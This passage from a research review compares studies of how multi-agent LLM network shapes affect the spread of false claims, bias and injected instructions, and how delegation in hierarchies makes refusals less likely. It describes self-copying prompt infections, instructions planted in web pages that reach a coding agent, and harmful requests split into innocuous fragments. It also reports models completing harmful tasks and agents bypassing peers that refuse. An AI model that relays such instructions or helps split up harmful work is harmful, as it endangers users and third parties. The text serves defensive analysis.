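| Share of shortest routes that start at or pass through the attacker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that static measures struggle to reflect actual safety, and that only their own measure, the share of routes, has some value. This is too harsh on centrality. The −0.9 is a correlation with accuracy, so it means that accuracy fell almost in step as the attacker became more central. A good measure of danger should do just that. (The share of routes correlates positively with *lost* accuracy on facts, so Yu and colleagues appear to have scored it the other way round.)

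Five graphs are too few to establish a rule, and centrality did not predict the results in mathematics, where the networks differed little. An operator also seldom knows in advance which agent will go wrong. Still, someone who knew the graph and the attacker's position could have ranked these networks fairly well on two of the three tasks, which would have been impossible from knowing the agents alone.

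### Near-immunity to bias

Bias hardly spread in these networks. The agents judged 103 stereotypes, such as the claim that all parents who don't discipline their children are failures, while one attacker defended the stereotypes. The honest agents ended at least 99.8% accurate in every topology. In the complete graph, even the attacker began to reject more of the stereotypes, and its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8%.

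The immunity to stereotypes came from the model. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B instead, accuracy on them fell from about 96% to 69% in the chain, 73% in the tree and 70% in the complete graph. The model also mattered for factual statements. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku started at about 78% accuracy and ended at 29% in the chain and 9% in the star. The chain and star were again the best and worst topologies, but the tree rose from fourth place to second.

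### A single biased message

Bias did spread in the experiment that Chataigner and colleagues published in November 2026. Their five agents predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years or will return to hospital within 30 days, rather than judging stereotypes. A biased prediction can look like an ordinary judgement. Each agent answers yes or no and gives a short reason. The experiment covers five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and all five agents run the same model each time.

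The experimenters replace what an agent says in one round with a yes for every man or a no for every woman, backed by a sexist reason. No agent is hostile, and the agent whose message was replaced answers normally if it speaks again, with the replacement message in its history. Each network runs once with the replacement and once without, from the same random seeds, so the experimenters can compare the two runs decision by decision.

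They measure three things:

- agent-level divergence, the share of later decisions that differ between the two runs, averaged over the agents that the message could have reached;
- final divergence, the share of cases in which the whole system's decision differs;
- bias adoption, the share of agents' decisions that moved towards the injected answer minus the share that moved away from it.

Replacing agents' messages changed chains and rings most, and fully connected networks and meshes least. In the chain with the larger Gemma model, agent-level divergence was 17% when the experimenters replaced the first agent's message and 30% when they replaced the fourth's, just before the last agent decides. With Qwen3-8B, one of the most easily swayed models, divergence in fully connected networks and meshes stayed low when they replaced the messages of up to three of the five agents, and reached only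 12% and 10%, respectively, with four.

In the star topology, the centre answers first, the four outer agents respond to it, and the centre then decides. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the centre's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and about 22% of the centre's own final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, but replacing all four changed about 13.5% of final decisions.

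Indirect bias was sometimes more effective than direct bias. The ring works like the chain, except that the fifth agent reports back to the first, which makes the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the fifth agent's message changed 14% of final decisions, but replacing the fourth's changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise open sexism from its neighbour, but not the same bias after the fifth agent had reworded it. Their reading of about a hundred cases supports this in part. Agents often rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions, because they now treated a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence when they had accepted it in the other run. A guard that looked for sexist language would not flag those messages.

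### How a majority vote absorbs errors

Fully connected networks and meshes decide by majority vote, while in the other three designs one agent decides. If all five agents agree at first, three must switch their votes to change the result. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of switching, the chance that at least three switch is about 0.9%.

When the experimenters replaced four messages in the second round of the mesh, Qwen3-8B had an agent-level divergence of 10% and a final divergence of 5%. The vote halved the effect rather than nearly removing it, presumably because several agents changed their answers on the same cases or because some votes were already close.

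A single final decision-maker offers no such protection. When the experimenters replace the fourth message in a chain, only the deciding agent is left to influence, so the two measures are equal.

Most of the clear evidence comes from the two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B in its ordinary mode, because Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode often changed their answers between runs even when no messages were replaced, in up to 39% of hospital cases. The ranking mainly shows how easily each network is disturbed, since a large divergence doesn't always mean that bias spread. Qwen3-8B moved towards the injected answers, but the larger Gemma model moved away from them in chains and rings. Replacement messages unrelated to gender often changed even more of Qwen3-8B's decisions, but in no consistent direction.

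### Why the rankings differ

The two experiments differ in much more than their results:

| | Yu and colleagues | Chataigner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | an attacker that argues in every turn | messages replaced in one round |
| Chain | two-way channels, everyone speaks every turn | one-way channels, each agent speaks once |
| Who answers before hearing others | every agent | every agent in dense networks, only the first speaker elsewhere |
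| Score | average accuracy of honest agents | share of decisions that change |
| Final decision | none | vote in dense networks, one agent elsewhere |
| Task | facts, commonsense, mathematics | predictions about people |

The difference between the two chains probably matters most. In Yu and colleagues' chain, the attacker's neighbour has already formed its own answer and also receives messages from an honest agent on its other side. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, the next agent receives only the biased message, before it has answered. The ring partly tests whether an earlier answer protects an agent, because its final decision-maker still has its own first answer. In every model, that agent changed its decision less often than the last agent in the chain did. But the ring also has an extra step, and the 28% for reworded bias shows that an earlier answer gives only limited protection.

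The attacker's persistence explains the size of the damage better than it explains how the topologies ranked. Chataigner and colleagues' dense networks run for only three rounds, and the effect of a message replaced in the first round faded between the second and the third. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on facts, by contrast, the attacker kept arguing, and most of the star's fall came after the third turn. After three turns, the chain stood at 89.3%, the complete graph at 88.4% and the star at 84.4%. The chain already led by then, so persistence alone can't explain its good result.

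If dense networks are dangerous mainly because a lying agent keeps sending messages, extra connections should do no harm when no agent lies. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using seven agents, no attacker and 448 claims rated by the fact-checking site Snopes. Agents exchanged verdicts until they agreed or ten rounds had passed. At the weighting that usually worked best, GPT-4o groups were right 79% of the time when each agent had two neighbours and 85% when each had six. Denser groups also agreed sooner and made more of their mistakes with high confidence.

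This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence. Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors are below 9 points, and the whole gain is smaller than that. After every exchange, a formula rather than the language model sets each agent's verdict by averaging it with its neighbours' verdicts, weighted by stated confidence. With equal weights in a complete graph, every agent would calculate the same average and the group would agree after one update. The reported average is about four rounds, so the formula can't fully describe what the agents did. The models are also old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3). In Yu and colleagues' runs without an attacker, denser networks did no better on facts.

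*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tests newer models. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answer questions under attack for five rounds. The share of false claims was 9.1% in a ring, 12.6% in a complete graph and 13.9% in a scale-free network, in which a few hubs hold most of the channels. Taken at face value, these results would support the view that dense networks and hubs are dangerous when an attack persists.

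The paper's figures are too inconsistent to support firm conclusions. It gives the rate of false claims without an attack as 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another, and accuracy under the same coordinated attack as both 90.3% and 81.7%. Running six agents for five rounds on its 1,317 questions would produce 39,510 answers in a single pass, but Jamshidi reports a total of 31,608 for the whole evaluation. The comparison of topologies also doesn't specify where in each graph the attack began.

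The choice of score alone can change which message replacement ranks as more harmful. Chataigner and colleagues leave out agents that spoke before the replaced message, since it couldn't have affected them, while Yu and colleagues average over every honest agent. When the fourth message in the larger Gemma model's chain was replaced, the last agent changed 30% of its decisions and the first three changed none. Yu and colleagues' method would average these to 7.5%. Replacing the first message affects all four later agents, so its figure is 17% under both methods. The late replacement therefore ranks as more harmful by Chataigner and colleagues' method and less harmful by Yu and colleagues' method.

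An accuracy score would also have hidden most of what Chataigner and colleagues found. They chose equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of true and false cases in each group, so answering yes for every man and no for every woman would be correct exactly half the time. Many of the decisions that changed went from wrong to right, and overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' attacker always defends a wrong answer, so nearly every agent it persuades lowers the score.

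The attacker's position matters most when one agent makes the decision. When Yu and colleagues moved their attacker from the hub of the star to an outer position, accuracy on commonsense questions rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%, still the lowest of the topologies they compared. Their outer attacker could speak to the hub and two neighbours in every turn, and no single agent made the final decision. In Chataigner and colleagues' star, the hub speaks first and makes the final decision, and the attacker's position mattered far more than the number of replaced messages, at least up to three. The hub's ability mattered too in Han and colleagues' star, which was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o at the hub and GPT-3.5 in one of its two branches, and 77% with the models swapped.

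Voting explains only part of the dense networks' good results, because their agent-level divergence was already lower than the chain's before any vote. Yu and colleagues did not use voting, and their averages can't show what a vote would have done. If five honest agents are right 80% of the time on average, a vote among them could be right every time if they err on different statements, or only 80% of the time if they all err on the same ones.

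How much false claims change agents' answers also depends on the task and the model. Average accuracy across Yu and colleagues' topologies fell from the first turn to the last by 18% of its starting value on facts but only 3% in mathematics, perhaps because an agent can rework a calculation more easily than it can check a fact from memory. In Chataigner and colleagues' chains, Qwen3-8B changed at most 15% of decisions about income but up to 44% of those about hospital readmission. The smaller Gemma model was more susceptible than Qwen3-8B on income but less susceptible on the other two tasks.

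Which topology is safest therefore depends on the source of the error, its position, the schedule, who decides, the task and the model. In the four-agent research team, a web reader that misreads one rainfall figure is like a single replaced message, and having the other agents answer separately and then vote would probably help. A web reader that an attacker controls, and that defends the false figure in every turn, is more like Yu and colleagues' attacker, and each extra channel from it lets it reach another agent.

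An experimenter could separate several of these explanations by testing both kinds of error on the same graphs, with agents speaking either all at once or in order, and with either a vote or a single decision-maker. Each graph would need eight tests. If the chain did well whenever its agents spoke all at once and badly whenever they spoke in order, the schedule would explain most of the conflict between the two rankings.

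## How topology changes the spread of injected instructions

An injected instruction usually does no harm until it reaches an agent with the power to carry it out, whereas a false claim can do harm wherever an agent accepts it. Suppose the web reader in the research team opens a page that contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The web reader can't comply, because it can only open pages. The coder can run a program that sends files, but it never sees the page. The attack works only if the web reader includes the instruction in its output, every agent on the way passes it on, and the coder treats it as part of the job.

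The danger therefore depends on how many relays lie between the entry point and the agent with the power to act, and on what each relay does to the text. In a chain, the coder reads the web reader's findings directly. In a star, the coordinator reads them first. It may leave the instruction out of its summary, or it may pass it to the coder as an official task, which makes it look more legitimate than before. (A harmful request from the user skips most of this journey, because it starts with the agent that plans the work.)

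*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea of an instruction that makes each agent copy it to the next. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents read only their predecessors' messages than when they all read the full history, because without a shared history the attack ends if one agent fails to copy the instruction.

### One attack on five topologies

*Don't Trust Your Upstream*, a December 2025 study, first tested two existing attacks designed for single agents. They worked on single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts, but never made a multi-agent system take a harmful action such as deleting a file. In one case, the attack took over the browsing agent, but the command did not spread to the other agents.

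They then designed an attack for networks. The attacker could plant text in a web page or a file but had no access to the agents, their memory or their messages. The target was an agent that could change files and run commands, and that took input only from other agents. The researchers built all five topologies in three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) and ran each with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Half the instructions asked for something irrelevant but harmless, such as a diagnostic command, and half for something harmful. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%. Averaged over frameworks and models, they were:

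| Topology | Agents | Harmless instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10 | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 7 | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 7 | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 7 | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 10 | 55% | 48% |

The topologies ranked in the same order for both kinds of instruction. The model mattered slightly more than the topology, with overall averages from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The frameworks differed by less than five points. All three models are now old, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

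Distance alone could explain the gap between the star and the chain. The planted text got past the first agent in about 78% of attempts with harmless instructions. In the chain, six more agents then had to pass the instruction on or carry it out, and the overall success rate of 59% implies that each did so about 95% of the time on average. If only two or three more agents were involved, the same rate per agent would give an overall rate of 68% to 71%, close to the star's 67%. The study can't separate the effect of shape from that of distance, because the distance between the entry point and the target differed across networks.

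The mesh doesn't fit this explanation. It had the lowest success rate, even though its shortest route from entry to target has three steps. When the researchers restricted the attack to that route, success in the mesh fell from 51% to 25% (averaged over both kinds of instruction). The more successful route had six steps. The researchers argue that an instruction gains influence when several agents repeat it over several rounds, which a short route doesn't allow. The entry agent's single link in the mesh may also limit the attack.

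When the attacker didn't know the topology, the success rate with GPT-4o fell from 53% to 17% for harmless instructions and from 46% to 5% for harmful ones. Keeping the topology secret is still weak protection, because the researchers could reconstruct the agents and channels by questioning the systems through their public interface. Their reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

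### What the relays rewrite

Relaying an instruction doesn't always change its text much. When a compromised agent in the chain broadcast an instruction, its similarity to the original fell only from 0.98 at the first agent to 0.90 at the seventh. Refusals may therefore account for more of the chain's losses than rewording does.

Rewording matters more when an instruction has to reproduce itself. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) measured how often such an instruction survived each step between agents. The rate was 74% when a language model had to write the text out again, 86% when agents shared a link to a fixed web page, and 96% when they shared a fixed software package. At those rates, 22%, 47% and 82% of attacks would survive five steps. Two networks with the same graph can therefore pose very different risks if one passes summaries and the other passes files.

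The format of a channel can also stop an instruction. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* includes 20 scenarios on two real applications, a research assistant and a financial trading system, and the attack succeeded in 17. One attack failed because the channel carried mostly numbers, which left little room for text that an agent might obey. In the other two failures, the planted text was saved to files that no agent read again during the run.

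### How much the proposed defence achieved

The same researchers propose a defence called T-Guard. It compares a screenshot of each page with the agent's description of the page and raises an alarm if the two don't match. It then uses the graph to estimate which agents the attack may have reached, and restricts what those agents can do.

T-Guard reportedly blocked 94.8% of attacks, but this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. About 48% of attacks succeeded without the defence and 5.2% with it, so T-Guard stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With T-Guard, the success rate ranged from 2.6% in the mesh to 8.2% in the ring. All these tests used Magentic-One with GPT-4o.

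The result weakly supports Premise 4, that topology-aware tools do better at comparable overhead. In a separate test, the screenshot check alone, which doesn't use topology, detected about 94% of attacks and raised false alarms in about 4% of harmless cases. If a guard blocked whatever the check caught, only about 3% of attacks would succeed, fewer than got past the full T-Guard, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable. The researchers measured the overhead of T-Guard's two parts separately, but not how many attacks each part stopped.

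### The epidemic model

Several papers from 2026 borrow their mathematics from the study of disease. In the model that Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use for errors, an "infected" agent is one that has adopted the bad text. In each round it passes the text along each outgoing channel with probability β, and it drops the text with probability δ. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* is infected in round *t*, then

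*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 otherwise. The first term covers agents that stay infected. The second covers healthy agents that catch the text from at least one neighbour.

Near the start, every *s* is small, and the square bracket is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The equations for all the agents then combine into one:

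*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] *s*(*t*)

Here *A* is the connection matrix, the table of all the *a*ᵢⱼ, and *I* is the identity matrix. In a network with two-way channels, repeated multiplication by *A* soon comes down to multiplication by a single number, its largest eigenvalue λ. Each round therefore multiplies the infection by about 1 − δ + βλ, and it grows if

(β/δ) × λ > 1

The eigenvalue λ of a six-agent star is √5, or about 2.24. This can be checked by hand by giving the hub a weight of √5 and each outer agent a weight of 1, then replacing each agent's weight with the sum of its neighbours' weights. The hub gets 5 and each outer agent gets √5, so every weight is multiplied by √5. With equal starting weights, the same method gives 2 for a ring and 5 for a complete graph. A chain has a slightly lower eigenvalue than the ring, 1.80, because its end agents have only one neighbour each.

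| Six agents | λ | Critical ratio β/δ | Growth per round if β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 0.56 | × 0.88 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | × 0.90 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 | × 0.92 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 0.20 | × 1.20 |

With the rates in the last column, the infection dies out in every network except the complete graph.

### Where the model goes wrong

Measurements of misinformation don't support the model's ranking of the complete graph as by far the most dangerous. In Yu and colleagues' test on facts, the complete graph was much safer than the star when there was one attacker. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports a similar result for six agents and one attacker trying to sway the group. Averaged over six families of models, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% from an outer position in the star.

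The most likely reason is that healthy neighbours also correct infected agents. In the model, an extra channel can spread the infection but has no effect on how fast agents recover. Suppose instead that each healthy neighbour corrects an infected agent at a rate *c*. In a network where every agent has *k* neighbours, a single infected agent infects others at a rate of *k*β and recovers at a rate of *kc*. The ratio of these rates is β/*c*, which doesn't depend on *k*, so it is the same for the ring and the complete graph.

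Three more problems appear in Xie and colleagues' own data. One is that β isn't constant. When they fitted the model to the spread of a harmless codeword through networks of five agents, β was 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the complete graph. The complete graph's eigenvalue is twice the star's, but its β × λ is only about 10% higher. Perhaps a single message has less influence on an agent that also reads three others.

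Another problem is that λ does not depend on where the infection starts. In two star-shaped systems, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at an outer agent infected only 10% to 16% of the system.

The threshold also fails for one-way chains. No message returns to an earlier agent, so λ is zero and the model predicts no outbreak. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a one-way chain. An infection that passes through every agent once can do harm without continuing to grow. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated measure of risk.

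### Why instructions can behave more like infections

Honest agents can correct a false rainfall figure by stating the right one, but their ordinary messages do little to counteract a hidden instruction they haven't seen. One copy of the instruction may also be enough to make an agent act. Recovery can also be rare. In *AgentWorm*, the instruction was written into the agent's startup files and remained there after five restarts in all 90 trials. The model should therefore work best for instructions that copy themselves faithfully, need only one exposure, and can do harm from any agent they reach.

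*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction of roughly this kind, which ties up each agent it reaches. Averaged over four language models, it affected 83% of agents in a chain, 91% in a ring and 95% in a star, the order that the eigenvalues predict. But it affected only 80% in a tree, which should fall between the chain and the star. In a separate test where five agents all read one shared chat, it affected 64% in one framework and about 80% in another. That set-up is close to a complete graph, so these results give little support to the eigenvalue model's most striking prediction. The language models tested are also old.

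As the recovery rate δ approaches zero, the infection passes the threshold in every network with two-way channels, so the threshold no longer separates safe topologies from dangerous ones. Topology still affects how fast the instruction spreads and which agents it reaches first. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, agents talked in random pairs. When their memory system favoured the instruction, it reached every agent in about 5 turns in a population of 10 and about 11 turns in a population of 50. It soon died out when the memory system did not favour it.

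An average rate of spread also may not show that a few agents do most of the spreading. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early on infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, depending on the model, but one agent infected 19. The averages come from only three runs per model.

The model estimates whether an infection will grow, so it does not predict whether an attack will reach one particular agent. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, the attacker needed only one route to the agent that could run commands. The attack succeeded least often in the mesh, even though the mesh was densely connected.

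### Reliability sets a minimum number of channels

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, July 2026), a paper on false claims, covers both the risk and the benefit of channels between agents. Extra channels can spread infections, but agents need to compare answers to be reliable, so a network can have too few channels as well as too many.

Their version of the threshold includes correction. An error keeps spreading if *q*τλ > 1, where *q* is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it and passes it on, and τ is the exposure that each channel delivers before the sender is corrected. Checking facts in advance or rejecting a claim on arrival lowers *q*, and correcting an infected agent sooner lowers τ. Here *q*τ replaces the β/δ of the simpler model.

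To model reliability, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers, which are all independent and equally accurate. If each of six agents is right 80% of the time and the target is 90%, a vote among three answers falls just short at 89.6%, while a vote among five reaches 94.2%. A fourth answer adds nothing because ties are broken at random. Each agent therefore needs at least four neighbours, which rules out the chain, the ring and the star. A network in which every agent has four neighbours is safe from takeoff only if *q*τ is below 0.25, and the complete graph only if it is below 0.20. If *q*τ is 0.25 or higher, no network of six such agents can both reach the accuracy target and be safe from takeoff.

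In general, if reliability requires *k*\* neighbours and every agent has the same number *k*, the safe range is

*k*\* ≤ *k* < 1/(*q*τ)

Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, again with a target of 90%. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach the target. With τ at 0.12, the safe range is 16 to 24 neighbours if *q* is one-third, but no number is safe if *q* is two-thirds. Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so real networks would probably need more neighbours or never reach the target.

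The upper limit depends on how agents distribute their messages. If each agent divides a fixed total influence among its recipients, adding a recipient weakens every channel, and the threshold is the same for every topology. The threshold is also less sharp than the formula implies. In simulations with 32 agents and a fixed exposure per channel, large outbreaks occurred in about 5% of runs when *q*τλ was 0.64 and about 20% when it was 1.20.

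Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of Grok 4.3 in a ring, a network with four neighbours each, and a complete graph. A planted false claim persuaded an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 immediate neighbours, respectively, which is one-third of those exposed in every case. The design almost guaranteed this result. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for the false report, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the one with the higher rating (or answered "unsure" if they were equal). Two of the six sources had a lower stated reliability than the false report, which is why it persuaded one-third of the neighbours. Each agent also answered only once, so honest neighbours had no chance to change its mind. The experiment confirms that more channels mean more exposure, but it doesn't show whether correction by honest neighbours would cancel the effect.

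### Entry points, powers and paths

A tool that checks only what enters and leaves the system will miss instructions passed between agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Injected instructions succeeded in 43% of attempts when placed in tool outputs and in 31% when placed in messages between agents. Each figure is for whichever of three models was most vulnerable to that type of attack. A general tool can also inspect messages between agents, but their wording may not show that they are dangerous. For example, a coding agent would receive the same words, "Upload these files", from a coordinator agent whether the request came from the user or a stranger.

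To tell them apart, a general tool would have to record the entry points (every agent that reads web pages, files, tool results or other outside material), the actions each agent can take, and the paths between the two, including shared memory and saved files. It would need to take each agent's powers from the permissions that software enforces, because an agent may not obey a limit set in its prompt. The tool could then list every route from outside text to a dangerous action and count the relays on each one. TrinityGuard's adapter already lists the agents and channels, so much of the work would be labelling the entry points and powers.

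*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the paths that text could take from whether agents adopt it, so the tool would need a record of each run as well as the list of paths. Paul and Nandy label every message with its origin, the task that produced it and the agents that contributed to it earlier. Each agent also signs its messages, but a signature proves only who sent a message. A coordinator misled by a web page would sign the instruction as its own, and only the list of earlier contributors would lead back to the agent that read the page.

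## Hazards of hierarchies and pipelines

A user's harmful request reaches the planning agent first, and it can become hard to recognize once that agent divides the work. Suppose a user wants the research team to work out when a particular woman is away from home. The planning agent tells the web reader to collect public posts from a local running club, and tells the coder to plot the times of one member's posts. Each job looks harmless, and only the planning agent, which did none of the work itself, saw the whole request. The same can happen in a pipeline (a chain in which each agent does one stage of the job), because later agents see only the output of the previous stage.

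### More agents, more chances to refuse

Dividing a task could also make a system safer, because each extra agent might refuse. Suppose the coordinator refuses a harmful request with probability *p*, each of *k* workers independently refuses its part with probability *w*, and any refusal stops the job. The request then goes ahead with probability

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)ᵏ

If a single agent refuses 75% of harmful requests, 25% go ahead. A team whose coordinator refuses just as often, and whose four workers each refuse 10% of the time, lets through about 16%. If the workers never refuse, the team lets through 25%, the same as the single agent. On these assumptions, a team accepts more harmful requests than a single agent only if its coordinator refuses less often than the single agent. A team can also do more harm by finishing more of the tasks it accepts.

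Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that delegation can either reduce or increase how often models carry out harmful tasks. They gave 49 harmful tasks to six models, first as single agents and then as pairs in which a coordinator could delegate to a worker running the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out 20% of the tasks alone and 4% as a pair, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 31% to 78%.

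The DeepSeek result is weaker than it looks. The coordinator's prompt pressured it to deliver, and the pair's figure fell to 47% without that pressure. The figure also counts every instruction that the worker carried out in full, even if the coordinator had already removed the harmful part. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's coordinator passed on harmful instructions in 29% of tasks, about as often as the single agent had complied.

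Extra refusals by individual agents help only if they stop the system from completing the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) reports that Magentic still called its workers even when its central planner had declined to produce a plan, though the workers usually refused too. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built consulting teams of agents that communicated by email. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and continued the work.

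### Thirteen architectures and a malicious user

The most detailed comparison comes from Hagag and colleagues, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their attacker is a user who can only type requests. The harmful tasks come from three benchmarks written for single agents: 100 tasks in a web browser (such as sending a phishing email), 44 on a desktop computer, and 160 requests for malicious code.

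The study tested 13 architectures: a single agent, six stars that divide the work differently, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents can see more of the system's memory. GPT-4o ran all 13 in all three environments. Five other models attempted the browser tasks, and of those five, two attempted the desktop tasks and one the code tasks. Task wording and scoring rules stayed the same throughout, and no agent's prompt contained safety instructions. The topology comparisons also used the same four specialist roles and gave each agent a private memory.

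The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, harmful | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Browser, legitimate | 92.9% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 81.0% |
| Code, harmful | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Code, legitimate | 58% | 48% | 56% | 54% |
| Desktop, harmful | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Desktop, legitimate | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

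The star topology was the most dangerous in the browser but the least dangerous of the three in code generation. The desktop results add little, because the range from 4.5% to 15.9% is only the difference between two tasks and seven.

Weakness at browser tasks in general explains little of the mesh's 7%, although the mesh also completed the fewest legitimate ones. When all its agents shared one memory, they completed 97.6% of legitimate tasks and still only 8% of harmful ones. Hagag and colleagues suggest that mesh agents refused more often because each could see the user's goal, whereas the star's specialists saw only the coordinator's instructions. If so, the comparison has the problem that Yang and colleagues warn about, because changing the graph also changed which agents saw the request. The number of agents also differed, with five in the star and four in each of the other two.

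### Which agents stopped refusing

One browser task was to pose as a vendor and email a manager to ask for confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the star configuration, the coordinator told one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the message, and told another to click "Send", and neither specialist refused.

The coordinator saw the whole request in this case and, as was typical, didn't refuse it either. The single agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, but the coordinator of four specialists refused only 45%. If the coordinator had refused 75% and the remaining tasks had gone as before, the star would have completed about 14% of the harmful tasks instead of 31%. Most of the increase therefore came from the coordinator's lower refusal rate, even though it was the only agent that had lost no context.

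The results depended heavily on how the coordinator divided the work. With a single executor, the star completed 3% to 5% of harmful browser tasks, depending on how the two agents shared the planning. These figures are lower than the mesh's 7%, which the paper wrongly calls the lowest of any multi-agent configuration. With two, three and four specialists, the star completed 38%, 27% and 31%. The coordinator of specialists is prompted to choose the next specialist and give an exact instruction, such as which box to fill. An agent choosing the next click may attend less to the purpose of the whole task. An experimenter could test this by giving the same prompt to a coordinator whose specialists don't exist.

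Lost context matters more for the workers. In the browser star, they refused only 2 of the 55 tasks that got past the coordinator. In the code star, they refused 43% of such tasks, presumably because an agent asked to write a program that floods a server with traffic can recognise what it does. The workers' refusals didn't make up for the coordinator's lower refusal rate at the planning stage, which was 26% of the code tasks, compared with 84% for the single agent. In the code chain, planning refusals fell to 8%. Hagag and colleagues think the order of design, coding, review and testing made malicious requests look like ordinary specifications.

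If missing context were the main cause, giving every agent the full history of actions and reasoning should have reduced the harm. It usually didn't:

| Harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Star, browser | 31% | 33% |
| Star, code | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| Star, desktop | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Mesh, browser | 7% | 8% |
| Mesh, code | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Mesh, desktop | 13.6% | 18.2% |

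This test is imperfect because the shared history may not have included the user's own words. But it suggests that a worker prompted to carry out instructions may do so even when it can see what they will lead to.

### Whether better models remove the hazard

These results may matter only for models with weak safety training. GPT-5.4, the newest model that Hagag and colleagues tested, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any architecture. For harmful code tasks, the paper's main text gives 0% in every architecture, but its full results show 1.2% (2 of 160 tasks) for the chain and 0.6% for one version of the mesh. By contrast, dividing the browser work between two specialists raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. If a better model makes every architecture safe, a developer can upgrade the model and keep a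 general tool.

The low percentages are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because they count only completed tasks. When GPT-5.4 worked as a planner that handed a structured plan to one executor, it took at least one harmful action in 28 of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 3 when it worked alone. In every other architecture, the figure was 6 or lower. On the desktop, it completed five harmful tasks (11.4%) alone and seven (15.9%) with a single executor, a difference of only two tasks.

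The code results provide almost no evidence about how workers handle fragments, because GPT-5.4 refused at least 98% of those requests at the planning stage and its workers rarely received a fragment. The requests also stated their purpose openly. A determined attacker would disguise it, and these tests don't show whether GPT-5.4's workers would notice.

Shen and colleagues tested the objection by replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. They compared single agents with teams on ten consulting jobs and two software jobs that set profit against ethics. The software jobs were a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a program for recommending news. With Opus 4.1, the teams behaved less ethically than single agents in consulting and on both software jobs. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in consulting and on the sepsis program but stayed the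 same size on the news program. The sepsis gap reopened with later models.

### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests newer Claude models on the two software jobs. The team has nine agents running the same model. A manager splits the job into eight modules and assigns each to a coder. The agents share a workspace but can't message each other. Neither the user nor any agent is malicious.

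In the sepsis job, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It can't meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score is the share of cases caught, so it shows which goal the agents favoured. In the news job, the program recommends 50 articles from a set in which the most popular ones are mostly false. The safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

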